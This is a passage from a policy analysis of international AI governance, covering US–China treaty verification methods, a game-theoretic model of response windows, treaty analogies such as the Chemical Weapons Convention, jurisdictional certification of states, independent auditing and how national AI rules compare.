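MIRI's draft lets a technical body change the thresholds, and its head could make emergency changes that last up to 30 days without the council's approval. The members would also review the whole agreement every three years. These provisions would help fix outdated thresholds, but more fundamental amendments need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep a bad rule that suited it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer avoids this problem by letting a two-thirds majority tighten existing limits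 for every member, but a majority vote doesn't help when there are only two members. Finke's five-year term protects better against bad rules, although it also gives every member a date on which the race might start again.

Governments might also misuse the powers a treaty gave them. MIRI's draft would have them track researchers, concentrate chips in a few places and monitor how people use the chips, and an authoritarian government could use these powers for other purposes. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That may be true, and it would favor the treaty over the race, but it doesn't justify every power in the draft. They also suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral control, which answer the objection more directly but would be difficult to enforce in a country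 without independent courts.

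## Detecting a breach and responding in time

A treaty between the United States and China would need verification, a way for each party to check that the other is complying, and it would have to detect a breach early enough for a response to matter. Inspectors could begin some checks within a year if both governments let them in. Most checks that would reveal fewer secrets still need years of development.

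### Why a state is harder to check than a firm

A regulator auditing a company can demand documents, enter the building and fine the company for refusing. An inspector from a rival country has none of these powers, and the government that might be cheating controls the police, the electricity records and the witnesses.

A state can also spend heavily to hide a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on a forbidden AI project and billions more on evading the checks. A company usually trains a model as cheaply as it can, but a state might choose a slow and wasteful method because inspectors are less likely to notice it. Scher and Thiergart therefore want checks that make cheating enormously more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training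 run take more than 100 times as long.

Inspecting an AI model also creates a risk that counting missiles doesn't, because the inspector might leave with a copy. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare for a similar reason, because the openness that reassures one country can threaten the other's security.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country used its chips as it declared, that this use complied with the rules, that the country didn't also use the same chips for something else, and that it has no large stock of hidden chips. Inspectors have to do all four well, because a government that wanted to cheat would look for the one they did worst.

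### What each method can show

The estimates of readiness below come mainly from these two reports:

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering chips and tracking them from the factory | Who owns new chips and where they should be | What the chips are doing, or where unregistered older chips are | No, but it could start within a year |
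| Checking a chip's location remotely | Roughly where the chip is | What it is doing | Not at the necessary level of security, which would take two to four years |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Small or well-hidden ones | Yes |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Whether the declared chips are there and nobody has altered them | What the chips are calculating, or what happens at undeclared sites | The technology does, but governments have not agreed to the access |
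| Power meters and devices that record network traffic | Whether chips did much more work than their owner declared | Small violations | Only in part, and not in a form that rivals could trust |
| Repeating a sample of the declared work | Whether the chips did that work as described | Work that nobody declared | In research, but rivals have no data centre that both trust |
| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Any kind of breach, including a hidden site | That there has been no breach | Yes |

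Chips are a good place to start monitoring because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors at these factories could record every new chip and track it to a registered data centre.

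Older chips are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. If no new chips go untracked, though, inspectors have to find the hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

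A remote location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Someone cheating can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another computer can then reply in its place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying such checks in American export controls first, which would test them before a treaty depended on them.

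Whether investigators can find a hidden data centre depends mainly on its size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a program that analyses satellite images found every data centre in its test sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. If a state deliberately hid its chips, investigators could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

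A treaty with a higher compute limit would be easier to enforce by satellite. Satellites would do little to enforce MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, because a site with 1,000 chips could soon exceed it. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 chips several months, and anyone trying to finish sooner would want a larger site, which would be easier to find.

Scher and Thiergart particularly like a method for checking known data centres that requires no access to code. The operator would divide its chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Slow connections can carry written answers to customers, but not the huge amounts of data that groups exchange when they train one model together. Inspectors would only have to monitor the cables and networking equipment. But the restriction might also prevent legitimate uses such as generating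 video, and developers could find ways to train with less communication between groups.

Power meters reveal fewer of an operator's secrets but are easier to fool. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, in data centres whose operators were not trying to deceive it. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training as ordinary use by running it more slowly, for example by 20 percent.

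Inspectors can check more directly by repeating randomly chosen parts of the declared work in another data centre and comparing the results. This requires access to the code, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. AI calculations also don't always give the same result twice, so inspectors have to allow small differences, and a cheat could try to hide something in them.

People may notice a breach that instruments don't detect. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, not counting everyone who built or maintained the data centres. Any of these people might report a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest rewarding those who do, letting them report anonymously, and holding regular meetings with inspectors so that a government can't easily keep a witness away. But a state could choose a small, loyal team and watch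 it closely, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

Ideally, each chip would securely record its own work, but the security features in today's chips are not good enough to rely on against a state. Baker and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020 using a laptop. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

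Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most were the least developed. Chips that measure their own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. Ansari argues that these chips need not be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find. International nuclear inspectors already use this standard, which is sensible but works only if an inspector sees the evidence while there is still time to respond.

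### How much time a government has to respond

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates that time with a model of two countries. A leader and a follower agree to pause frontier AI development, and one of them may secretly carry on. Three quantities determine how long the leader has to catch a follower that cheats:

- **Catch-up time** is how long the follower would take to reach the level at which the leader paused.
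- **Implementation delay** is how long the leader would need to restart its own programme after discovering the breach.
- **The response window** is the catch-up time minus the implementation delay. The leader has to discover the breach within this window.

The follower begins six months behind, but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. This help shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower has to do most of the last part by itself. In a simplified version of the model, catch-up time divided by the original lead is

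(1+u) × ln(1+u) / u

where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. If u is 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead.

The window shrinks because both countries keep installing computers during the pause. Computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of racing firms. Research speed doubles when computing power quadruples, so a secret programme started after a year of waiting could go about twice as fast as one started on the first day. If the follower cheats on the first day, it catches up in 12 months. If it complies for a year first, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7.

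The gap between the two countries' models stays the same throughout the pause, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower could overtake the leader by cheating. A government that watched only the gap would not notice this. Suppose inspectors take ten months to discover a breach. That is soon enough if the follower begins to cheat at the start of the pause, but if it begins a year later, it will have overtaken the leader before the inspectors find out.

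### How monitoring deters a breach

Gan then asks when both countries would prefer to keep the agreement. Before the cost of monitoring, each country gets one of four payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

If a country catches its rival cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and both end up racing. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 to the rival if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is. This is no better than complying if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent.

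That chance is 1−e^(−mw), where w is the response window in months and m is the rate at which monitoring would discover a breach. To deter cheating, the countries need

m ≥ 0.383 / w

The 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5, the ratio of a country's gain from cheating successfully to its gain from complying, both measured relative to a race. Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m. Neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so m can't be higher than 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that maximum rate, deterrence needs a window of at least 6.89 months.

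| Months since the pause began | Response window | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from complying, after paying for monitoring | Better than racing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

After 18.9 months, the window falls to 6.89 months, and from then on monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. This 18.9-month limit is much shorter than the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed. If the leader needs one month to restart, the limit falls to 14.8 months. Halving the cost of monitoring raises it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

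The countries could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and verify that too. This would make cooperation safer and more valuable to both, which would extend the date to month 25.5. The window shrinks only because computing power grows, so limiting the number of new chips would address the cause directly.

In this model, with just enough monitoring at the start to deter cheating, a country that did cheat would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for. Even if they spent everything they gained from the agreement on monitoring, a breach on the first day would succeed about half the time. The agreement holds because both governments judge cheating by its average result, but a leader who enjoyed taking risks might cheat anyway.

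### How far to trust the clock

The general point seems sound. If computing power keeps growing, a secret programme can advance faster the longer a pause has lasted. The dates are much less certain, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that everyone believes what they find. A real government accused of cheating would deny it, and the argument could use up much of the time available to respond.

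Gan's follower may also be too weak to represent China. The leader could match the follower's own research with 1.7 percent of its computing power. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, China has at least 1.12 million frontier AI chips, more than 5 percent of the world total. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement could not start unless monitoring became cheaper.

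Other assumptions could move the date either way. The leader might cheat too, and Gan fixes the follower's window for catching it at 12 months. If that window also shrinks, cooperation could end after 12.4 months. On the other hand, Gan treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in the simulation the original leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. If only the final result mattered, a breach by the follower would be much less dangerous.

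The threat to restart may be the weakest part of the argument. A country that answers a breach by racing makes a catastrophe more likely, which it signed the agreement partly to avoid. The payoffs above assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In Gan's simulation of a race, the chance is 80 percent, and at that level the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than restart immediately. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable, but the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

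Governments could instead threaten sanctions or cut off chip supplies. Baker and colleagues list several such responses. These would not carry the same risk of catastrophe, but a country that expected to gain superintelligence might accept a few years of sanctions.

### Whether verification would expose too much

Chatham House, a research institute in London, argues that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It adds that the United States has no reason to constrain its AI industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home. In its view, these positions make an enforceable agreement politically impossible for now.

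The objection is serious, but it does not apply equally to everything inspectors might want to see. Chinese companies already publish the weights of some of their best models, so those weights are not secret. Unreleased models, military models and training methods are secret, and the United States would be just as reluctant to show its own to Chinese inspectors. Some checks don't require any of this information. Inspectors can count chips, watch the cables between them or confirm that a computer is switched off without learning anything about a model's weights.

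Checking what a computer has actually done is harder, but Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a way to do it without showing the inspectors the data. It has four steps:

1. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre turn the data into hashes, short codes that work like fingerprints. The inspectors receive the hashes but can't reconstruct the data from them.
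2. The operator keeps the original data. It can also see everything the inspectors receive, because a passive splitter in the optical fibre gives it a copy, so it can make sure that no secrets are leaking.
3. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a sealed facility. If the operator has changed anything, the hashes won't match.
4. The facility repeats the calculations and checks them against the rules. It reports the result without showing anyone the data.

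The inspectors would need to check relatively few records. If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, a random sample of 3,200 would include at least one false record 96 percent of the time, however much data the centre handled. The design also does not require both countries to trust any single processor, since either might suspect the other of hiding a flaw in it.

This is a good answer in principle, but nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months, but they leave the separate problem of the sealed facility to others. Their device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the data centre through the cables, but it would not stop the work itself. Stolen model weights are large, but an employee could remember an important research idea and walk out with it.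 The method also requires guards or cameras around the building, and it can't find undeclared buildings.

Hardware could overcome most of the objection about weights, but it isn't ready yet, and China and the United States would still have to let foreign equipment into some of their most sensitive buildings. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic that physical inspections could often replace technology that isn't ready, but inspections would require the kind of access that Chatham House thinks China would refuse.

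Chatham House expects serious cooperation only after a crisis. If governments wait until then to develop the hardware, Ansari's estimates suggest it could take five and a half to eight years to become widespread. In the meantime, they would have to choose between intrusive inspections and an agreement they could not check properly.

### What three kinds of agreement would need

A dialogue between two governments needs very little verification, because neither gives anything up by talking. But neither can be sure that the other has reported every AI incident, so both would rely on their intelligence agencies to detect unreported ones.

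A limit on training needs the most inspection. Inspectors would have to register chips, watch factories and large data centres, check what the chips were doing and search for hidden sites, all within the response window. They might manage this for a high limit that only huge data centres could break. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as better algorithms make smaller sites dangerous. A treaty could try to slow progress in algorithms by restricting research, as MIRI proposes, but inspectors would then have to monitor that research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how they might do so, and warns that such studies could also help people evade the rules.

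A ban on a military use would be harder still to verify, even though it sounds more modest. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check whether a frontier model was trained on weapons data, but note that a small model may be enough for a narrow military task. An army could train one without a large data centre, and could change a weapon's software after the inspectors had left. Scher and Thiergart's study does not cover autonomous weapons.

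Nuclear command systems probably can't be inspected, because anyone who could confirm that a person must approve a launch would also learn a lot about how to disrupt one. The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons may hold without inspections, since neither government has much to gain from breaking it, but an army that expects autonomous drones to win its next battle has a much stronger reason to break a similar promise about those drones.

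## Agreements between states that are applied to firms

Companies build most frontier AI, so a government that promises another government to limit frontier AI has to keep much of that promise by regulating those companies. Many treaties already work this way, with each government meeting its duties to the others by making and enforcing rules for the companies on its territory.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention reaches a company

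The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and nearly every country belongs to it. Its negotiators had to deal with chemicals that have peaceful uses as well as military ones. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into inks and dyes, but a weapons programme can turn it into mustard gas. Suppose a company makes 50 tonnes of it a year. The convention reaches that company in four steps:

1. The company's government promises other governments never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons.
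2. The government passes a national law. It has to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids the state to do, and make violations a crime, under the article reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VII National Implementation Measures*.
3. The company declares what it makes to a National Authority, an office that every member must set up. For thiodiglycol, the duty begins at one tonne a year. India's plans for its authority, available on the legal database Indian Kanoon, included checking declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness.
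4. International inspectors visit. The plant makes more than ten tonnes, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can inspect it at 48 hours' notice and compare what it finds with the declaration.

The company answers to its own government throughout. If it lies, a national court can punish it, but the OPCW can't. If the government never passes the law, or knows about the lie and does nothing, the government has broken its promise to the other members.

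The national law that applies an agreement to firms can weaken it. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but its chemical companies did not file their first declarations until 2000. The American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and a rival that claimed the same power would seem to be hiding something.

Inspecting companies also does little about a government that makes chemical weapons itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers this case in its first article, which binds the state directly and forbids "any military preparations to use Chemical Weapons", as quoted in *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, the schedule to India's law. Syria joined the convention in 2013, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017. Any member can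 demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar arrangement for AI, called jurisdictional certification. A new International AI Organization would certify that a country regulates its AI companies to an agreed standard, but would not certify the companies themselves.

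| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Jurisdictional certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Governments, in the treaty | The new organisation, working with national regulators and companies |
| What the company does | Declares its chemicals | Gets a licence to train large models or run a large data centre |
| Who checks the company | Its government and international inspectors | Its government |
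| Who checks the government | The OPCW and other members | The new organisation |
| What a government risks by failing | Losing its rights as a member, or a referral to the United Nations | Losing access to other countries' AI markets and chips |
| Armed forces | Covered | Not covered |

To earn a certificate, a country would need suitable laws and the ability to enforce them. Trager and colleagues suggest that the country license any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the firms that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms.

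Trade would give countries a reason to take part. Certified countries would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips. Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines but cannot punish anyone. But the US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from flying to America if that country's oversight falls short of the international standard.

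The organisation could also make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally, each country would prefer that others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker. With this condition, a country that kept trading with a rule-breaker could lose its own certificate, so countries would punish rule-breakers by default. However, if one or two large markets left, others might follow, and the system could collapse.

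The countries might not need a treaty. Each could adopt the trade rules in its own law, and a private body could set the standards. The agreement between governments might therefore be informal, while the duties on companies would be legally binding.

One good reason to certify states is that only a government can fine a company, shut down its data centre or compel it to open its records. Another is that governments are wary of foreign inspectors, who might take a company's secrets home. If each country inspects its own companies, the national regulator acts as what Trager and colleagues call a "firewall". The international organisation needs to know whether the regulator does its job, but doesn't need to see the models.

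The firewall has gaps because some standards reveal secrets. Suppose an American company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power. The licensing threshold should then fall, but explaining why would reveal to every other country that the method exists. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a new threshold without giving its technical reasons, though they admit that this would persuade other countries less; rivals would probably suspect that they were being tricked.

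Certifying states is also crude, because a careful company loses its foreign customers if its country is uncertified. A careless company in a certified country can keep selling abroad until its regulator catches it. Customs officers also can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. They think trade restrictions on uncertified countries could comply with international trade law if they were necessary for safety and not disguised protectionism.

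A bigger difficulty is that exclusion would hardly threaten the United States and China, the two countries whose rivalry matters most, because the United States has many of the best models and chips and China has a huge market of its own. They might still join if each wanted the other's companies under control, but then each would be joining mainly because the other did.

Trager and colleagues cite aviation's safety record to support their model. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded its international organisation, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of this improvement. Countries also had little reason to want unsafe airlines, whereas some may want to develop AI faster than a safety standard allows.

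### What "civilian" leaves out

The proposal covers all AI except systems built under a government's direct authority for sensitive work, such as defence or spying. Trager and colleagues give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, private companies lead the field, and in 2022 they invested about $47 billion in the United States, compared with about $3 billion from the federal government. Second, rules for civilian technology have successful models to copy. Third, arms control is slow and often fails. Trager and colleagues still want governments to pursue military agreements in parallel.

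This order of work is sensible because armies buy a lot of civilian technology, so safer civilian models would probably make some military systems safer too. But the restriction leaves out the programmes that a rival government is likely to fear most. It also creates an incentive to move a project into the defence ministry when civilian rules become inconvenient.

### What company frameworks could supply

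An agreement between states needs technical content, including a list of dangerous abilities, tests for them and the safeguards that a failed test should trigger. Trager and colleagues point out that a few private organisations hold much of the necessary expertise. The international aviation body draws on industry experts through technical panels, and an AI organisation could use company safety frameworks in the same way.

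The frameworks have enough in common to be useful. Most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, as does the one from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They consist largely of if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a safeguard once a model has a particular ability. Holden Karnofsky set out the case for them in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does.

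Governments could make the same kind of promise to one another. For example, the United States and China might agree that if a model developed in either country could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon, that country's government would block its release until the developer had shown that its safeguards worked. An official who thought models would never become this capable would expect to give up nothing by agreeing. Both governments also have reason to fear terrorists, so neither would gain much by cheating.

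An if-then commitment on automated AI research would be much harder to keep. A government would have to admit that its companies had a system that could speed up all their later work, and then make them stop or slow down just when the lead was most valuable. It would be tempted to find that the system had not quite met the threshold. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its own threshold, but this had little consequence for the company because its policy did not require it to halt.

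A shared test would help, but governments would have to agree on which test to use, who runs it, what score counts as a failure and how soon after a failure the safeguard must be in place. They might use a compute threshold to decide which models must be tested.

The safeguards in company frameworks are mostly meant to prevent misuse by customers and theft of model weights. A government would want its companies to prevent both even without an agreement. Its rival would gain some protection from terrorists, but would be no less afraid of what the government itself might do with the model. The frameworks are therefore more useful for an agreement against shared enemies than for one that limits the race between states.

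### Auditors between distrustful governments

Someone also has to check that companies follow the agreed rules. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) think in *Frontier AI Auditing* that competing governments are unlikely to give each other the deep access needed for these checks, and suggest using independent auditors as trusted intermediaries. An auditor could study an American company's confidential records and tell the Chinese government only whether the company had complied.

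They describe four levels of assurance, with estimates made in January 2026 of when each could be ready:

| Level | What the auditors do | What could still escape them | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test a system for a few weeks or months, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Anything the company deliberately hides | Already possible |
| 2 | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
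| 3 | Monitor the company for years with full access to its models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4 | Use several independent teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records, and take apart sample chips | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the fourth level "treaty-grade" and suggest that verifying cooperation between the United States and China may eventually require it, though they think it is infeasible today. When the stakes are very high, someone who believes a company will take every chance to cheat would not rely on a third-level audit. Rival governments tend to expect such cheating from each other, so only the fourth level would be good enough for a limit on the most dangerous models.

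The date of late 2027 assumes heavy investment and looks optimistic, because the fourth level depends on secure hardware and Ansari estimates that chips that can measure their own computation will take several years. Money is a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues guess that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the top two levels several million dollars a year, which is very little for a frontier developer.

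Finding an auditor that both governments trust could be harder than paying for one. China's intelligence law would stop Washington from trusting a Chinese auditor with an American model, and Beijing would be just as suspicious of an American auditor. A firm from a third country might do better. In a partial precedent from the 1990s, the United Nations hired Lloyd's Register, and later the Swiss company Cotecna, to check goods entering Iraq under its oil-for-food programme. Cotecna had employed the UN secretary-general's son, and although an inquiry found no evidence that this had won it the contract, the connection damaged confidence in the programme. An AI auditor would face far more scrutiny, including from both governments' intelligence services.

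At the fourth level, Brundage and colleagues expect that governments would probably have to take part, and that the audit teams might need security clearances and members from several countries. Such teams would look a lot like an international inspectorate, and governments would have to negotiate most of the same questions about access.

Auditors also need a standard, which can be a company's own policies, the law or the industry's best practice. A company whose policy has a competitor clause could weaken its safeguards and still pass an audit against that policy. The proposal is also written for companies that keep their model weights private, so it is less suited to Chinese developers that publish theirs. Lower-level audits would still be useful practice. They would show which records auditors need and how companies can protect their secrets, before two governments had to depend on this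 knowledge.

### How far national rules already agree

A certifying organisation would find it easier to write a common standard if countries already had similar rules. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked at 19 countries and the European Union. None hosts a frontier developer by their definition, but together they include many of the markets from which certified countries would exclude others. The researchers examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills for four functions:

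| Function | How common it is | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing serious risks | 16 jurisdictions have at least one provision | Only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide legal duties that reach developers |
| Testing models and checking claims | 16 jurisdictions, with 136 provisions | Only six of the provisions are in binding law |
| Prohibiting uses, abilities or outcomes | 127 prohibitions | None takes effect at a defined level of ability, and more than half don't mention detection |
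| Reporting serious incidents | Half the jurisdictions have a duty of their own | Only three provisions set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

Schwab and colleagues find that the 20 jurisdictions broadly agree on what to regulate but differ in how binding their rules are. Eleven cover all four functions, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those.

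Even the two most similar laws differ. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the developer can try to prove otherwise. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 3×10²⁵ operations would therefore be subject to the stricter European duties but not the Korean ones. This kind of difference is probably the easiest to settle because negotiators can argue about a number. In 15 of the 17 jurisdictions that define this kind of AI, coverage instead depends on whether a model fits a written description.

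The prohibitions would be even harder to combine. Ninety of them forbid a use, such as making sexual images of children, and only 24 forbid an ability. Just one deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none deals with offensive hacking. On loss of control, an Australian state government's framework includes questions about limits on self-replication and an off switch, while India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions. Both are reasonable, but a system could satisfy one and fail the other.

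Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Certification would require the power to enforce rules as well as the ability to test models. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close such gaps at home before they agree internationally on which AI capabilities to prohibit. A government could, for example, give its existing safety institute the power to delay a model's release.

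A certifier would have to consider more than a country's laws. The study lists no binding law for Japan, but an expert told the researchers that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Another country may have a strict law but no one to enforce it. The study records what the documents require, not what happens in practice. Its categories come partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU looks the most complete. It also leaves out defence and national security, because many of these laws exempt them and governments often keep their military rules secret.

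### A certified state with a military training programme

An imaginary country, Norland, has a certificate from the International AI Organization. Its regulator is competent, and its companies obey the law. Its defence ministry then buys 20,000 advanced chips, puts them on a military base and spends five months training a model for cyberattacks. The training takes about 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the level at which a Norlandic company would need a licence.

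Norland keeps its certificate because the standard covers only civilian AI and the ministry built the model for a military purpose. Other countries therefore have no grounds to stop importing Norland's products. Certification may even have helped the ministry, since certified countries can buy advanced chips more easily. A chip register, which Trager and colleagues suggest as an option, might show that 20,000 chips had gone to a military base, but the organisation could not order Norland to stop.

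Norland's neighbour and rival, Sudland, is also certified. Its officials learn about the base from satellite images and have to decide whether to build one of their own. Good civilian regulation in Norland doesn't reassure them, and might even alarm them if Norland's companies are moving carefully while its army is not. Auditors can't help either, because they have a contract with the companies and no right to enter the base.

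Hiring a contractor to train the model would make little difference if the contractor worked under the ministry's direct authority. A licensed commercial model would have passed a safety test, but if the ministry bought one and trained it further, nobody outside the ministry would have to test the new version.

The outcome would be different if Norland's army had made nerve gas. Norland would then have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention even if every chemical company in the country had filed perfect declarations, and Sudland could demand an inspection of the base. The convention makes one exception for military research. A member may keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes, such as testing gas masks, but it must declare the facilities that make them and let inspectors in.

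Governments could add a similar rule to an AI agreement. Each army might declare its large data centres and stay below an agreed amount of computing power, without revealing what it used the chips for. Sudland could then cite a specific limit and would have the right to check compliance. Norland would have to let foreign inspectors count chips on a military base, which is much more than certification requires.

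## Arguments over the basis of an international regime

Two governments could have standards for companies, a hotline, a treaty and limits on military data centres at the same time, so arguments over the basis of an international regime are mostly about which to build first and whether the others would follow.

### Four places to start

Scher and colleagues, the MIRI researchers who drafted the strictest treaty, would begin with an agreement between the United States and China. They think that superintelligence built too soon could kill everyone, and that only a halt binding all competitors would prevent this. Someone who agrees has little reason to spend years on company standards that don't limit how fast AI is developed.

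In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) preferred to begin with good domestic rules for firms, which other countries could copy when an opportunity came. Ball saw "currently no path" to global governance because the United States and China were in conflict over so much else, and thought that policing a worldwide limit might require worldwide surveillance.

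Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could opt into yearly audits by one of them. In return, the law would protect the developer from lawsuits over harm that other people did with its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball expects private bodies to work across borders more easily than governments do. But legal protection may be a weak incentive in countries where AI companies rarely face lawsuits.

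In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick predict a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single starting point and no authority above them all. Climate policy already works this way, through treaties, a scientific panel, development banks and networks of cities. Klein and Patrick give three reasons for governing AI the same way. Governments have to make progress on several problems at once, each problem needs an institution with different members, and treaties take so long that early progress will have to come from non-binding rules.

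*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate them through AI, and that this threat should deter any state from trying. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. US officials would rather rely on staying ahead. The Trump administration believes international governance would hinder the United States in competing with China, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

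Some supporters of the first two positions have since moved towards each other. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan, published in 2026, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. Within weeks, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the same group, said that it might be good to start domestically. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, now says that a plan for slowing down is necessary and that the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

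### What the companies ask for

The companies no longer argue that voluntary promises are enough. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for American law released on 2 June 2026, OpenAI wrote that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments" and that no single lab should decide how fast AI advances. It wants compulsory audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and it wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test the most capable models before release.

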